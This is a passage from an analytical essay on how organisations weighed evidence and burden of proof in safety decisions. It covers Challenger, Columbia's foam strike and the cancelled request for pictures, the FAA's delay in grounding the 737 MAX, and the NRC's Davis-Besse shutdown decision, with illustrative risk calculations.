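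The Rogers Commission was much harsher. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to worry about losing the customer, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if the seal problem dragged on. Mason, however, said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

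Rule-following does not explain everything the managers did. NASA's procedures required them to report launch constraints to Aldrich's program level, above Marshall, but the Commission found that his level never learned of the constraint on the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that everyone had known about the O-ring problem, but the records of the review before the *Challenger* launch did not mention it.

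It is harder to show that Marshall's managers knew they were taking a serious risk. Hardy said that "no one in their right mind would knowingly accept increased flight risk" to save a few hours. Anyone in his position would say this after an accident, but he had also refused to overrule Thiokol before the launch. Vaughan's account seems to better explain why Marshall had come to see damaged rings as normal, while customer pressure better explains why Thiokol's managers changed their minds in half an hour with almost no new data.

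## Columbia: when the missing evidence was not collected

In January 2003, seventeen years after *Challenger*, shuttle engineers again had a serious worry and too little data to settle it. This time they could probably have got the data within days, because the US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit. NASA asked for the pictures and then cancelled the request.

*Columbia* lifted off on 16 January with seven people aboard. After 82 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Fragile tiles protected the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry, and panels of a harder material, reinforced carbon-carbon, protected the front edges of the wings. The foam had made a hole in one of these panels. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and the shuttle broke up, killing the crew.

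### Three requests for pictures

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the flight day by day from e-mails, logs and transcripts. The day after launch, film analysts found that debris had struck the shuttle, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its climb. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, about getting pictures from the military.

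NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out what the foam had done. On 21 January, the sixth day of the flight, a contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, who ran shuttle systems integration, how to get pictures. The team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, also e-mailed engineering managers in Houston to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable cameras. On the morning of 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team running the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and none of them knew of an official request. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

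The engineers took this as a final answer to their own request, although managers had partly been responding to Hale's call. A contractor's manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". Most team members shrugged when investigators later asked them what that meant.

Rocha wrote an e-mail saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to try to get the pictures through another channel. Rocha declined, thinking that managers would not change their minds without definitive data.

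### A model tested only on small debris

Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, a formula for how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. The formula was based on tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Crater gave a depth greater than the thickness of the tile, which suggested that the foam might have exposed the aluminium underneath.

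The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But nobody had checked whether Crater also overestimated damage from much larger debris.

The engineers assessed the wing panels with a similar formula, based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and their only scenario for a panel strike involved an angle of 21 degrees. They reasoned that because foam is less dense than ice, a panel could survive a foam strike at up to 21 degrees, just enough to cover that scenario. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

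On 24 January the team reported that its analysis had not shown a danger to the flight, and stressed how uncertain the analysis was. Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, gave the Mission Management Team a short spoken summary. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion quickly turned to whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed that it would. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

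Managers had therefore not overruled a finding that *Columbia* was in danger. By 27 January Rocha and other engineers in Houston also accepted that there was no safety issue, though most of the structural engineers there still wanted pictures. The managers' mistake was to accept a reassuring answer without asking how much it depended on guesses they could have checked with a photograph.

### Needing proof to get the evidence

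The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had required engineers to prove the strike was dangerous, when the usual rule was to prove that a situation was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand when they tried to stop the *Challenger* launch. *Columbia*'s engineers wanted only a photograph, but to get it they had to show that the damage might be serious, and they needed the photograph to do that.

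Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, asked Boeing's analysts why they wanted pictures. They replied that something the size of a large cooler had hit the shuttle at 500 miles per hour. Schomburg pressed them for more reasons.

Asking to inspect a system should require much less evidence than asking to stop it, because an inspection is usually far less disruptive. Ham worried that turning *Columbia* towards the cameras would interrupt experiments. That was a real drawback, but investigators found no sign that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be or how much trouble taking them would cause. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

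NASA had handled an earlier strike differently. In December 1988, debris hit *Atlantis* during launch, and mission control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. *Columbia* had no arm on its last flight, but its crew could have inspected the wing on a spacewalk.

### Why looking seemed pointless

At a meeting on 21 January, Ham said of the foam strike that "there is not much we can do about it". Schomburg also believed that nobody could do anything about severe tile damage.

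If this belief were correct, pictures could not have helped the crew, however likely the damage was. Suppose instead that there was a 5% chance of fatal damage, a 50% chance that pictures would reveal it, and a 50% chance of then saving the crew. Taking pictures would have had a 1 in 80 chance of saving them (5% × 50% × 50% = 1.25%).

But the managers had not studied whether a rescue was possible, so they had little reason to be certain that it wasn't. If they had been 90% sure that nothing could be done, and the other figures stayed the same, taking pictures would still have had a 1 in 800 chance of saving seven people. That seems well worth losing a few hours of experiments.

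The belief was also hard to correct because managers saw little reason to look for damage if no rescue was possible, and people were unlikely to plan a rescue without evidence of damage. Robert Daugherty, a landing gear engineer in Virginia, and a colleague in Houston wanted to simulate a landing with two flat tyres, a possible consequence of the strike. They at first ruled it out because the Mission Management Team had not asked for it. They then looked into running the simulations after hours, because astronauts were using the simulator for training. The simulations showed that the crew could survive such a landing, but the results never reached the managers running the flight.

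Pictures taken during the flight would have been useful even if the crew were beyond help, because NASA was about to launch another shuttle with the same kind of foam. Ham was helping to manage the next launch, and most of her questions about the strike were about that launch. Managers arranged to have photographs of *Columbia*'s wing rushed to Houston after landing, but this would provide evidence only if the shuttle came back.

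### Whether NASA could have saved the crew

The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, rejected the idea that NASA could have done nothing. "Doing nothing is obviously the wrong answer," he told a Senate committee in May 2003, as The Washington Times (2003) reported. At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had known about the hole.

The study assumed that pictures on the third day were inconclusive and that a spacewalk on the fifth day revealed the damage. The crew would then have rested to make their supplies last. Their canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air would have run out on about 15 February.

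- **Rescue:** Technicians working around the clock could have prepared *Atlantis* for launch by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. That left five days to reach *Columbia* and move its crew across by spacewalk.
- **Repair:** Astronauts could have packed the hole with scraps of metal and a bag of water, which would freeze. NASA rated this as high risk because it could not confirm that the patch would survive re-entry.

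The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the rescue challenging but feasible, provided that the countdown was flawless and NASA knew before the seventh day that the damage was potentially catastrophic. NASA cancelled the request for pictures on the morning of the seventh day. Rocha's request, made late the previous afternoon, had probably come too late for this plan, but Page's request on the second day had come early enough.

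Launching *Atlantis* would also have exposed four more astronauts to the same unfixed foam problem. NASA's planners knew the wing had a hole, whereas managers in January would have had to choose between a risky rescue and a risky landing on less certain evidence. The study therefore shows that a rescue was possible, but not how likely it was to succeed.

### How foam became a maintenance matter

NASA's original design rules prohibited the fuel tank from shedding debris. On the first shuttle flight in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that workers replaced more than 300. Shuttles returned from later flights with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles. Workers repaired the gouges before the next flight, and staff came to see foam debris mainly as a "turnaround" issue, one that affected how long it took to prepare a shuttle for its next launch.

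Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that held the shuttle to its tank. After this ramp's first known foam loss, in 1983, NASA's rules required managers to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case once workers had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork contained no mention of fixing the foam.

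After another loss of foam in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted risk" and another said that foam was not a safety issue. Managers increasingly confused the two, although an accepted risk is still a danger. Like the damaged O-rings, the foam losses are an example of normalization of deviance.

In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, foam from the same ramp gouged the insulation on one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. Film analysts recommended classifying this as an anomaly, which would have required an answer before the next launch. Managers instead gave the tank project a deadline to find the cause, then let that deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s flight. This was NASA's best chance to pause, because the shuttles were on the ground and a pause would mainly have delayed the schedule.

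NASA's leaders wanted to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Many employees felt pressure to meet the deadline, though senior managers denied that the pressure was excessive.

Ham attended the review that approved flying again after the October strike. When she reread the review's reasoning during *Columbia*'s flight, she e-mailed her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". She recognized the weak argument before she knew the outcome, but she was asking whether it would support the next launch. The next day she asked colleagues whether they could rule out dangerous foam damage altogether, and Austin replied that they could not. Her messages suggest that she underestimated the danger to *Columbia* rather than knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, though a tight schedule may have made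 the reassuring view easier to accept.

### What 112 flights without a loss can show

One slide at that review showed that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, but the risk could still have been fairly high. According to the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* independent tries, its chance on each try could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 112 flights, the limit is about 2.7%, or one loss in 37 flights.

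The rule estimates how high the risk could be before a record with no losses became surprising. If each flight has a probability *p* of a loss, the chance of *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, the limit is close to the natural logarithm of 20 divided by *n*, or about 3/*n*. The exact limit for 112 flights is 2.6%.

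The actual risk could be far below this limit. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck put the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for about 40% of that, or 1 in 2,500. At that risk, the chance of 112 flights without a loss from debris would be about 96%. At a risk of 1% per flight, it would still be about a third, so the record could not rule out either figure.

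The slide also gave too much weight to flights on which no large piece of foam had come off. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the left bipod ramp on six earlier flights, two of which NASA had missed. Even if all six are fair tests of what a large piece can do, six safe returns are compatible with a risk of up to 39% each time. (This figure uses the exact formula because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few tries.) Cameras had not captured the ramp clearly on about 40 other flights, so there may have been about four more losses. If those are included, ten safe returns would lower the limit to 26%.

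NASA's safety office told the same review that there was a 99% chance that foam would not come off the area again. Its calculation included the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, and omitted several known losses from the left ramp. The left ramp had actually lost foam on about one flight in ten.

### How people judge a near miss

Each flight that lost a large piece of foam and landed safely may have been a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar for a success and a near miss, but different for a failure. Experience at NASA did not prevent people from treating a near miss as a success.

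In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley paid students to run a simulated Mars rover and decide each day whether to risk damaging its wheels. All the students saw the same data on past failures, but only some also read about near misses. Those who did made riskier choices because the danger felt smaller to them. A safe outcome can justify lowering an estimate of risk if the estimate doesn't already account for it. These students already had failure data, so feeling safer because of the near misses is harder to justify, unless they doubted the data.

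*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports the same pattern with natural hazards. People who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a particular interest in risk. A second study varied the stated probability of hurricane damage, and near misses still made people less willing to evacuate.

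The effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. In *Close encounters*, Dillon also cites a study of real evacuations in 1996, which found that when one hurricane missed South Carolina, this did not make residents ignore the next.

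On *Atlantis*'s 1988 flight, debris from a booster knocked off a tile, and the heat of re-entry damaged the structure beneath. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the shuttle's commander thought the heat might have burned through without it. NASA improved the booster material that had come off and closed the case. The flight could have reminded NASA how close it had come to disaster, but fourteen years later, managers compared *Columbia*'s strike mainly with foam losses that had caused only minor damage.

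People at NASA recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency, according to research co-authored by Peter Madsen and described in ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

### Responding to an ambiguous threat

In *Facing ambiguous threats* (2006), Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson use *Columbia* to examine how organizations respond to signs that may or may not point to a catastrophe. They attribute NASA's weak response to group dynamics and cultural barriers. In an earlier chapter, *The Recovery Window*, Edmondson and colleagues describe the period after a warning in which people can still prevent the harm. The window for rescuing *Columbia*'s crew lasted only a few days.

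Edmondson and colleagues distinguish two ways of using that time. In a confirmatory response, people rely on existing beliefs and routines and wait for clear evidence that something is wrong. In an exploratory response, they temporarily treat the threat as real, bring together people with different expertise and run quick tests. The response of NASA's managers was mostly confirmatory. The Mission Management Team met five times in 16 days, although the rules called for daily meetings.

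Roberto and colleagues recommend learning to recognize early signals, practising teamwork in advance and encouraging experiments. One of their examples is the rapid response team, hospital specialists staff can call when a patient seems to be getting worse, before anyone knows why. Antwerp Management School's *Houston we have a problem* (2020) draws on this research and adds that leaders should give a task force a clear mandate and the resources it needs. The Debris Assessment Team had the right experts but no clear mandate, and managers gave it little direction beyond a date for its results.

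This advice comes largely from case studies such as *Columbia*, and cases chosen because they ended badly cannot show how often exploration would have found nothing. An organization that explored every odd signal in depth would also have little time for anything else. The advice is most convincing when a quick test takes little effort and waiting could make the harm irreversible, as with *Columbia*'s wing.

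The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that pictures of every shuttle in orbit become a standard requirement. Engineers would then no longer have to prove a "mandatory need" for the pictures, and a manager who wanted to skip them would have to explain why.

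## The Boeing 737 MAX: waiting for data while the aircraft flew

*Columbia*'s managers cancelled a request for evidence that could have settled their question. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, did want more data about the Boeing 737 MAX, but it twice decided to let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. It knew much more the second time, so the two decisions should be judged separately.

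The software at fault was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. An aircraft stalls if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Two sensors near the nose measure this angle, and when one showed a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing on the tail. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the original version worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps fully retracted, and a high reading from either sensor could trigger it. One broken sensor could therefore make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

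### Flying on after the Lion Air crash

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of the system, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the crash.

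On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines. If the stabilizer moved without a command, pilots were to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which cuts power to the motor that moves it. FAA officials had removed the draft's only mention of MCAS because they thought an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told the House committee that the directive's long list of symptoms did not point clearly to MCAS. She said an MCAS failure also looked quite different to pilots from an ordinary runaway stabilizer, which made it slower to diagnose. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked about it.

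Stephen Dickson, who took over the FAA in 2019, told a hearing that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash when it let the MAX keep flying. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had decided by 7 November that Boeing must change the design. The FAA therefore had little doubt that the fault was real, but it did not know how often pilots would cope with it.

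### The projection of 15 crashes

On 3 December the FAA estimated the danger using its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. It made these assumptions:

- The fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years.
- One crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, gives the time allowed as 10 seconds.
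- A crash would kill everyone aboard, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The FAA's risk analysis estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS, or about one crash every two years. The Columbian reports that any figure above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least a directive, and the FAA had already issued one. An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the board had judged the directive and Boeing's own bulletin sufficient until new software was ready, and that Boeing's risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's.

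The House committee called this gambling with the public's safety. But the 15 crashes were a forecast for three decades with no fix, which nobody was proposing. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and there were fewer than 400 aircraft, not 4,800. If the risk is spread evenly over aircraft and years, the FAA's assumptions imply about a 2.4% chance of a crash in seven months with a fleet of 387. That chance depends heavily on how many crews would fail:

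| Crews who fail to cope | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash within seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 70% |

The later grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). At about $1 billion a month, a seven-month grounding would have cost $7 billion. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure US transport officials use, a crash that killed 190 people and led to a grounding like the real one would be a loss of about $22 billion. By this rough estimate, grounding was the cheaper choice if the chance of a crash before the fix was above 7/22, or about 32%. That would require about one crew in six to fail.

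These figures leave out airlines and passengers, and someone who gives deaths more weight would ground the fleet at a lower level of risk. Still, if 99 in 100 crews really would have coped, keeping the aircraft in service was defensible.

### An assumption nobody had tested

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he arrived at such a figure for a different risk analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to mishandle a failure, got hugely varying answers and settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

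A National Academies panel that reviewed the method in 2022 recommended collecting real data on how crews perform and providing guidance on how much a result could change if its inputs were wrong. It also recommended independent review. The panel found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method. The panel could not examine the MAX analysis because the FAA declined to discuss it.

Boeing already had some evidence against the assumption. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. The result was a good reason to run more tests, though a single test can't establish a failure rate.

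A small simulator study could have shown that the assumption was badly wrong. If one crew in six would fail, the chance that 20 crews would all cope is under 3%. Confirming the FAA's figure would have been much harder, since by the rule of three about 300 crews would all have to cope. Crews in a simulator may also expect trouble and do better than they would on an ordinary flight. But a test with 20 crews could have started within weeks, without data from the wreck. The FAA did schedule simulator sessions on training for the revised software, but they were due on 13 March 2019, the day it grounded the fleet.

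Boeing and the FAA instead spent much of the winter checking whether anyone had broken the rules. In a December presentation, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had identified the problem of false sensor data but had not analysed it in one safety assessment, and had not redone that assessment after making MCAS more powerful. Boeing concluded that this broke no regulations, and a draft FAA review in February 2019 also found no violations. Following the procedures had not made the aircraft safe, as was also true of NASA's waivers for the shuttle's O-rings.

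The FAA could hardly have approved the old software as a new design that winter, because it had already decided that Boeing must replace it. Letting aircraft already in service keep flying with it doesn't by itself show status quo bias, since grounding them is expensive. But Boeing also delivered nearly 150 new aircraft between the two crashes, taking the fleet to 387. Holding back those deliveries would have disrupted airlines' plans without taking any aircraft out of service. The FAA could also have named MCAS in its directive or required simulator training, both much cheaper than grounding the fleet.

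It is unclear whether senior officials considered the December analysis. The FAA would not tell the committee who had seen it. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, said he was not familiar with the details. He confirmed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait, and said that pilots were part of the system. In a briefing on 14 February 2019, he and other FAA officials told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

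### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346.

| Date | Other regulators | The FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX, followed by Indonesia | Receives preliminary flight data, and tells other countries that it has no data to justify action |
| 12 March | Singapore and Australia ground it, followed by Britain and then the rest of the European Union | An engineer drafts a new risk analysis. In the evening, the agency says it has no basis for a grounding |
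| 13 March | Canada grounds it | Sees new evidence in the morning and grounds the MAX at 3 p.m. |

Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, said on 12 March that the agency's review of the safety record "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that other regulators had supplied no data to justify it. The FAA had found "no systemic performance issues" in the data from operators and pilots. That was weak reassurance, because MCAS became dangerous only when a sensor failed, and thousands of flights with working sensors could not show how crews would cope with a broken one.

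In April 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the two accidents looked similar, but officials there and at headquarters "opted not to do so". AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) describes this as overruling the engineers. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* disputes this and says the officials were waiting until they could interpret the data. Both accounts are compatible with the inspector general's wording.

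The engineer's draft of 12 March put the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. One official noted at the time that this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The December assumptions imply a chance of only about 0.7% for the same fleet and period, so the estimate had risen about fortyfold in three months.

The engineer never finished the analysis, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data were missing. Yet in December 2019 the FAA told FlightGlobal that a risk analysis "completed on 12 March" had supported the grounding. If this was the same analysis, the FAA was defending itself with work it had thought too incomplete to act on.

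The crash record alone gives a similar answer. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry estimates of roughly two fatal crashes per million MAX flights. If 387 aircraft each made five flights a day, that rate would mean about a 21% chance of another crash in 60 days. With only two crashes to go on, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% range is about 3% to 57%. These figures are probably somewhat high, since nobody would have made this calculation without a second crash. But even 3% is about four times the risk implied by the December analysis.

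### What changed the FAA's position

In its defence, the FAA argued that two similar-looking crashes might still have different causes. Its preliminary flight data on the second crash were too crude to compare with the detailed record from Lion Air. Officials had also heard that the aircraft's configuration in the second crash might rule out MCAS. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that the inspector general accepted that the FAA's wait for detailed data "aligned with its typical processes", but called those processes outdated.

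On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two aircraft overlaid, and they were alike. The FAA had also received more precise satellite data. Investigators at the crash site had found part of the mechanism that moved the flaps, and it was in the retracted position. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted, so this finding removed an important reason to doubt that MCAS was involved. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet".

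The FAA grounded the aircraft before anyone had read the Ethiopian flight recorder, so it acted without proof that MCAS had caused the second crash. Its standard of proof could therefore be met without establishing the cause, but it had placed the burden of proof on the case for grounding, and until that morning it treated an unclear cause as a reason to keep flying. Regulators elsewhere had no better data, but they considered two crashes of a new aircraft type within five months enough to stop flights until someone could explain the similarity. FAA officials told the inspector general they were frustrated that other countries had acted before anyone had data linking the accidents.

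The FAA had certified the MAX and publicly defended it, so grounding the aircraft was more embarrassing for the FAA than for a regulator that had mostly relied on the FAA's judgement. The House committee also pointed out that Bahrami had spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing, though he had played no part in certifying the MAX. His quick change of mind suggests that he sincerely wanted data, but it doesn't rule out that incentives influenced him. By then nearly every other major regulator had grounded the aircraft, and letting it keep flying had also become riskier for the FAA's reputation.

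### The price of waiting three days

A 25% chance of a crash in 60 days is about 0.5% a day. At 190 deaths per crash, each extra day of flying by the whole fleet would cause nearly one death on average, and the chance of another crash within three days would be 1.4%. Grounding the fleet would have cost about $33 million a day, at the average rate of Boeing's later losses.

On those figures, grounding was the better choice if another crash would have caused a loss of about $7 billion or more. The deaths alone would come to about $2 billion at $10 million each. A third crash might well have cost billions more in lost trust and orders, especially after the FAA had publicly refused to act. A short pause would also probably have cost much less than $33 million a day, because many of Boeing's losses built up as the grounding continued. But if the draft assumed that the two crashes shared a cause,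 and there was only an even chance that they did, the break-even loss doubles to $14 billion.

The FAA's order covered only the 74 aircraft of US airlines and any others in US territory. This narrower scope reduces the cost of a pause and the harm it could prevent by similar proportions, so the comparison between them changes little.

The figures favour grounding, but not overwhelmingly. The need for more data adds little to the case for continuing to fly, because investigators could have got the same information from the wreckage, the satellite data and the flight recorder with every MAX grounded. If the evidence had shown on 13 March that MCAS was not at fault, the FAA could have lifted the order, and the needless pause would have cost Boeing at most about $100 million.

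According to HSToday, the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions, such as whether to ground an aircraft, and review whether its numerical guidelines still meet its needs. The FAA agreed. A written process would at least show whether officials had compared the consequences of grounding the aircraft with those of letting it fly, or had simply kept it flying until someone gave a reason to ground it.

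### Why the 2024 grounding took one day

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. Australian Aviation's *FAA lifts MAX 9 ban but puts Boeing on notice* (2024) reported that inspections then found loose bolts on other aircraft.

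In 2019 the FAA waited three days after the second crash before grounding the MAX. The evidence in 2024 was easier to act on, partly because it pointed more clearly to a problem with the aircraft. FAA officials had attributed much of the Lion Air crash to its crew, but a hole in the side of an aircraft could not be the pilots' mistake. The damaged aircraft had also landed, so investigators could examine it at once.

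The FAA could also see how the pause would end, because mechanics could check each aircraft for loose bolts. On 24 January the FAA (2024) approved an inspection process for the grounded fleet. Each inspection would take 12 to 24 hours, AVweb reported, and Alaska Airlines planned to start flying its aircraft again two days later. In 2019 every MAX had the same faulty software, so no inspection could clear an individual aircraft. A grounding could have ended quickly if the evidence had cleared MCAS, but otherwise it would last until Boeing had redesigned the software. That prospect may have made officials reluctant to order even a short grounding.

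The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the evidence. By 2024, after 346 deaths and several investigations, FAA officials had much more to fear from grounding an aircraft too late than they had in 2019. They might have acted just as quickly on a less obvious fault.

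## Davis-Besse: what a regulator must show to order a shutdown

Nobody could find out whether the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a fault without shutting it down, whereas investigators could study the two 737 MAX crashes whether or not the rest of the fleet was flying. In November 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, had to decide whether to order a shutdown based mostly on evidence from other plants.

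### Cracks at similar reactors

The reactor at Davis-Besse is covered by a thick steel lid, called the vessel head, with 69 tubes called nozzles passing through it. The water in the reactor is under high pressure and contains boric acid. A crack along the length of a nozzle can let water leak out, but a crack around its circumference is more dangerous because the pressure could eject the nozzle and let the cooling water escape. If the backup systems then failed, the core could melt.

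In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles at two of its reactors. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of the 12 reactors most susceptible to cracking to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they would still meet the safety rules without an inspection. In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reports that staff chose the date for practical reasons, to give operators five months to plan a shutdown and book scarce inspection equipment.

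By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed date. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. The company told the NRC that an earlier shutdown would be expensive, could affect the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, and would expose inspectors to extra radiation.

The evidence of a fault was strong but indirect. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had cracks running around a nozzle. FirstEnergy itself estimated that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles. NIRS, an advocacy group, later quoted an internal NRC message in which a FirstEnergy vice president acknowledged "a high likelihood" of leaks.

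On 21 November the NRC's staff sent the five commissioners a draft shutdown order. The head of the NRC's reactor office had written that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run past 31 December without the inspection, and the agency's lawyers had no objection to the order.

### Two votes with different questions

On 27 November an NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, said the commissioners had the draft order, and asked what the company could do to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned. It also offered to lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, keep backup systems available by postponing maintenance, and have an operator ready to respond to an accident.

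Between 12 and 16 NRC staff then met for several hours. The manager running the meeting asked them to choose between the offer and the order, and three chose the order. He then asked whether they thought a nozzle ejection or another serious safety event would happen before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely. The three dissenters later said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC never issued the order.

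People who were unsure about the reactor could reasonably choose the order on the first vote, but they had no grounds for objecting on the second, because being unsure is not the same as expecting an accident. The burden of proof had shifted, much as it had for Thiokol's engineers on the night before the *Challenger* launch. The staff's answer was also less reassuring than it sounds, because the NRC's own figures imply about a 1 in 400 chance of a nozzle ejection in those seven weeks. That is unlikely, but the design rules call for an "extremely low probability" of such a failure.

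### What the shutdown revealed

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February and found cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through. But in early March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick.

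*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adds that the lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure. In an early 2003 memo, the NRC estimated that the cavity could have withstood twice the operating pressure. However, GAO's consultants describe two later tests in which a similar cavity in a spare vessel head burst at 2,000 and 2,700 pounds per square inch, compared with Davis-Besse's operating pressure of 2,185.

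The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

### Guidance borrowed from licence changes

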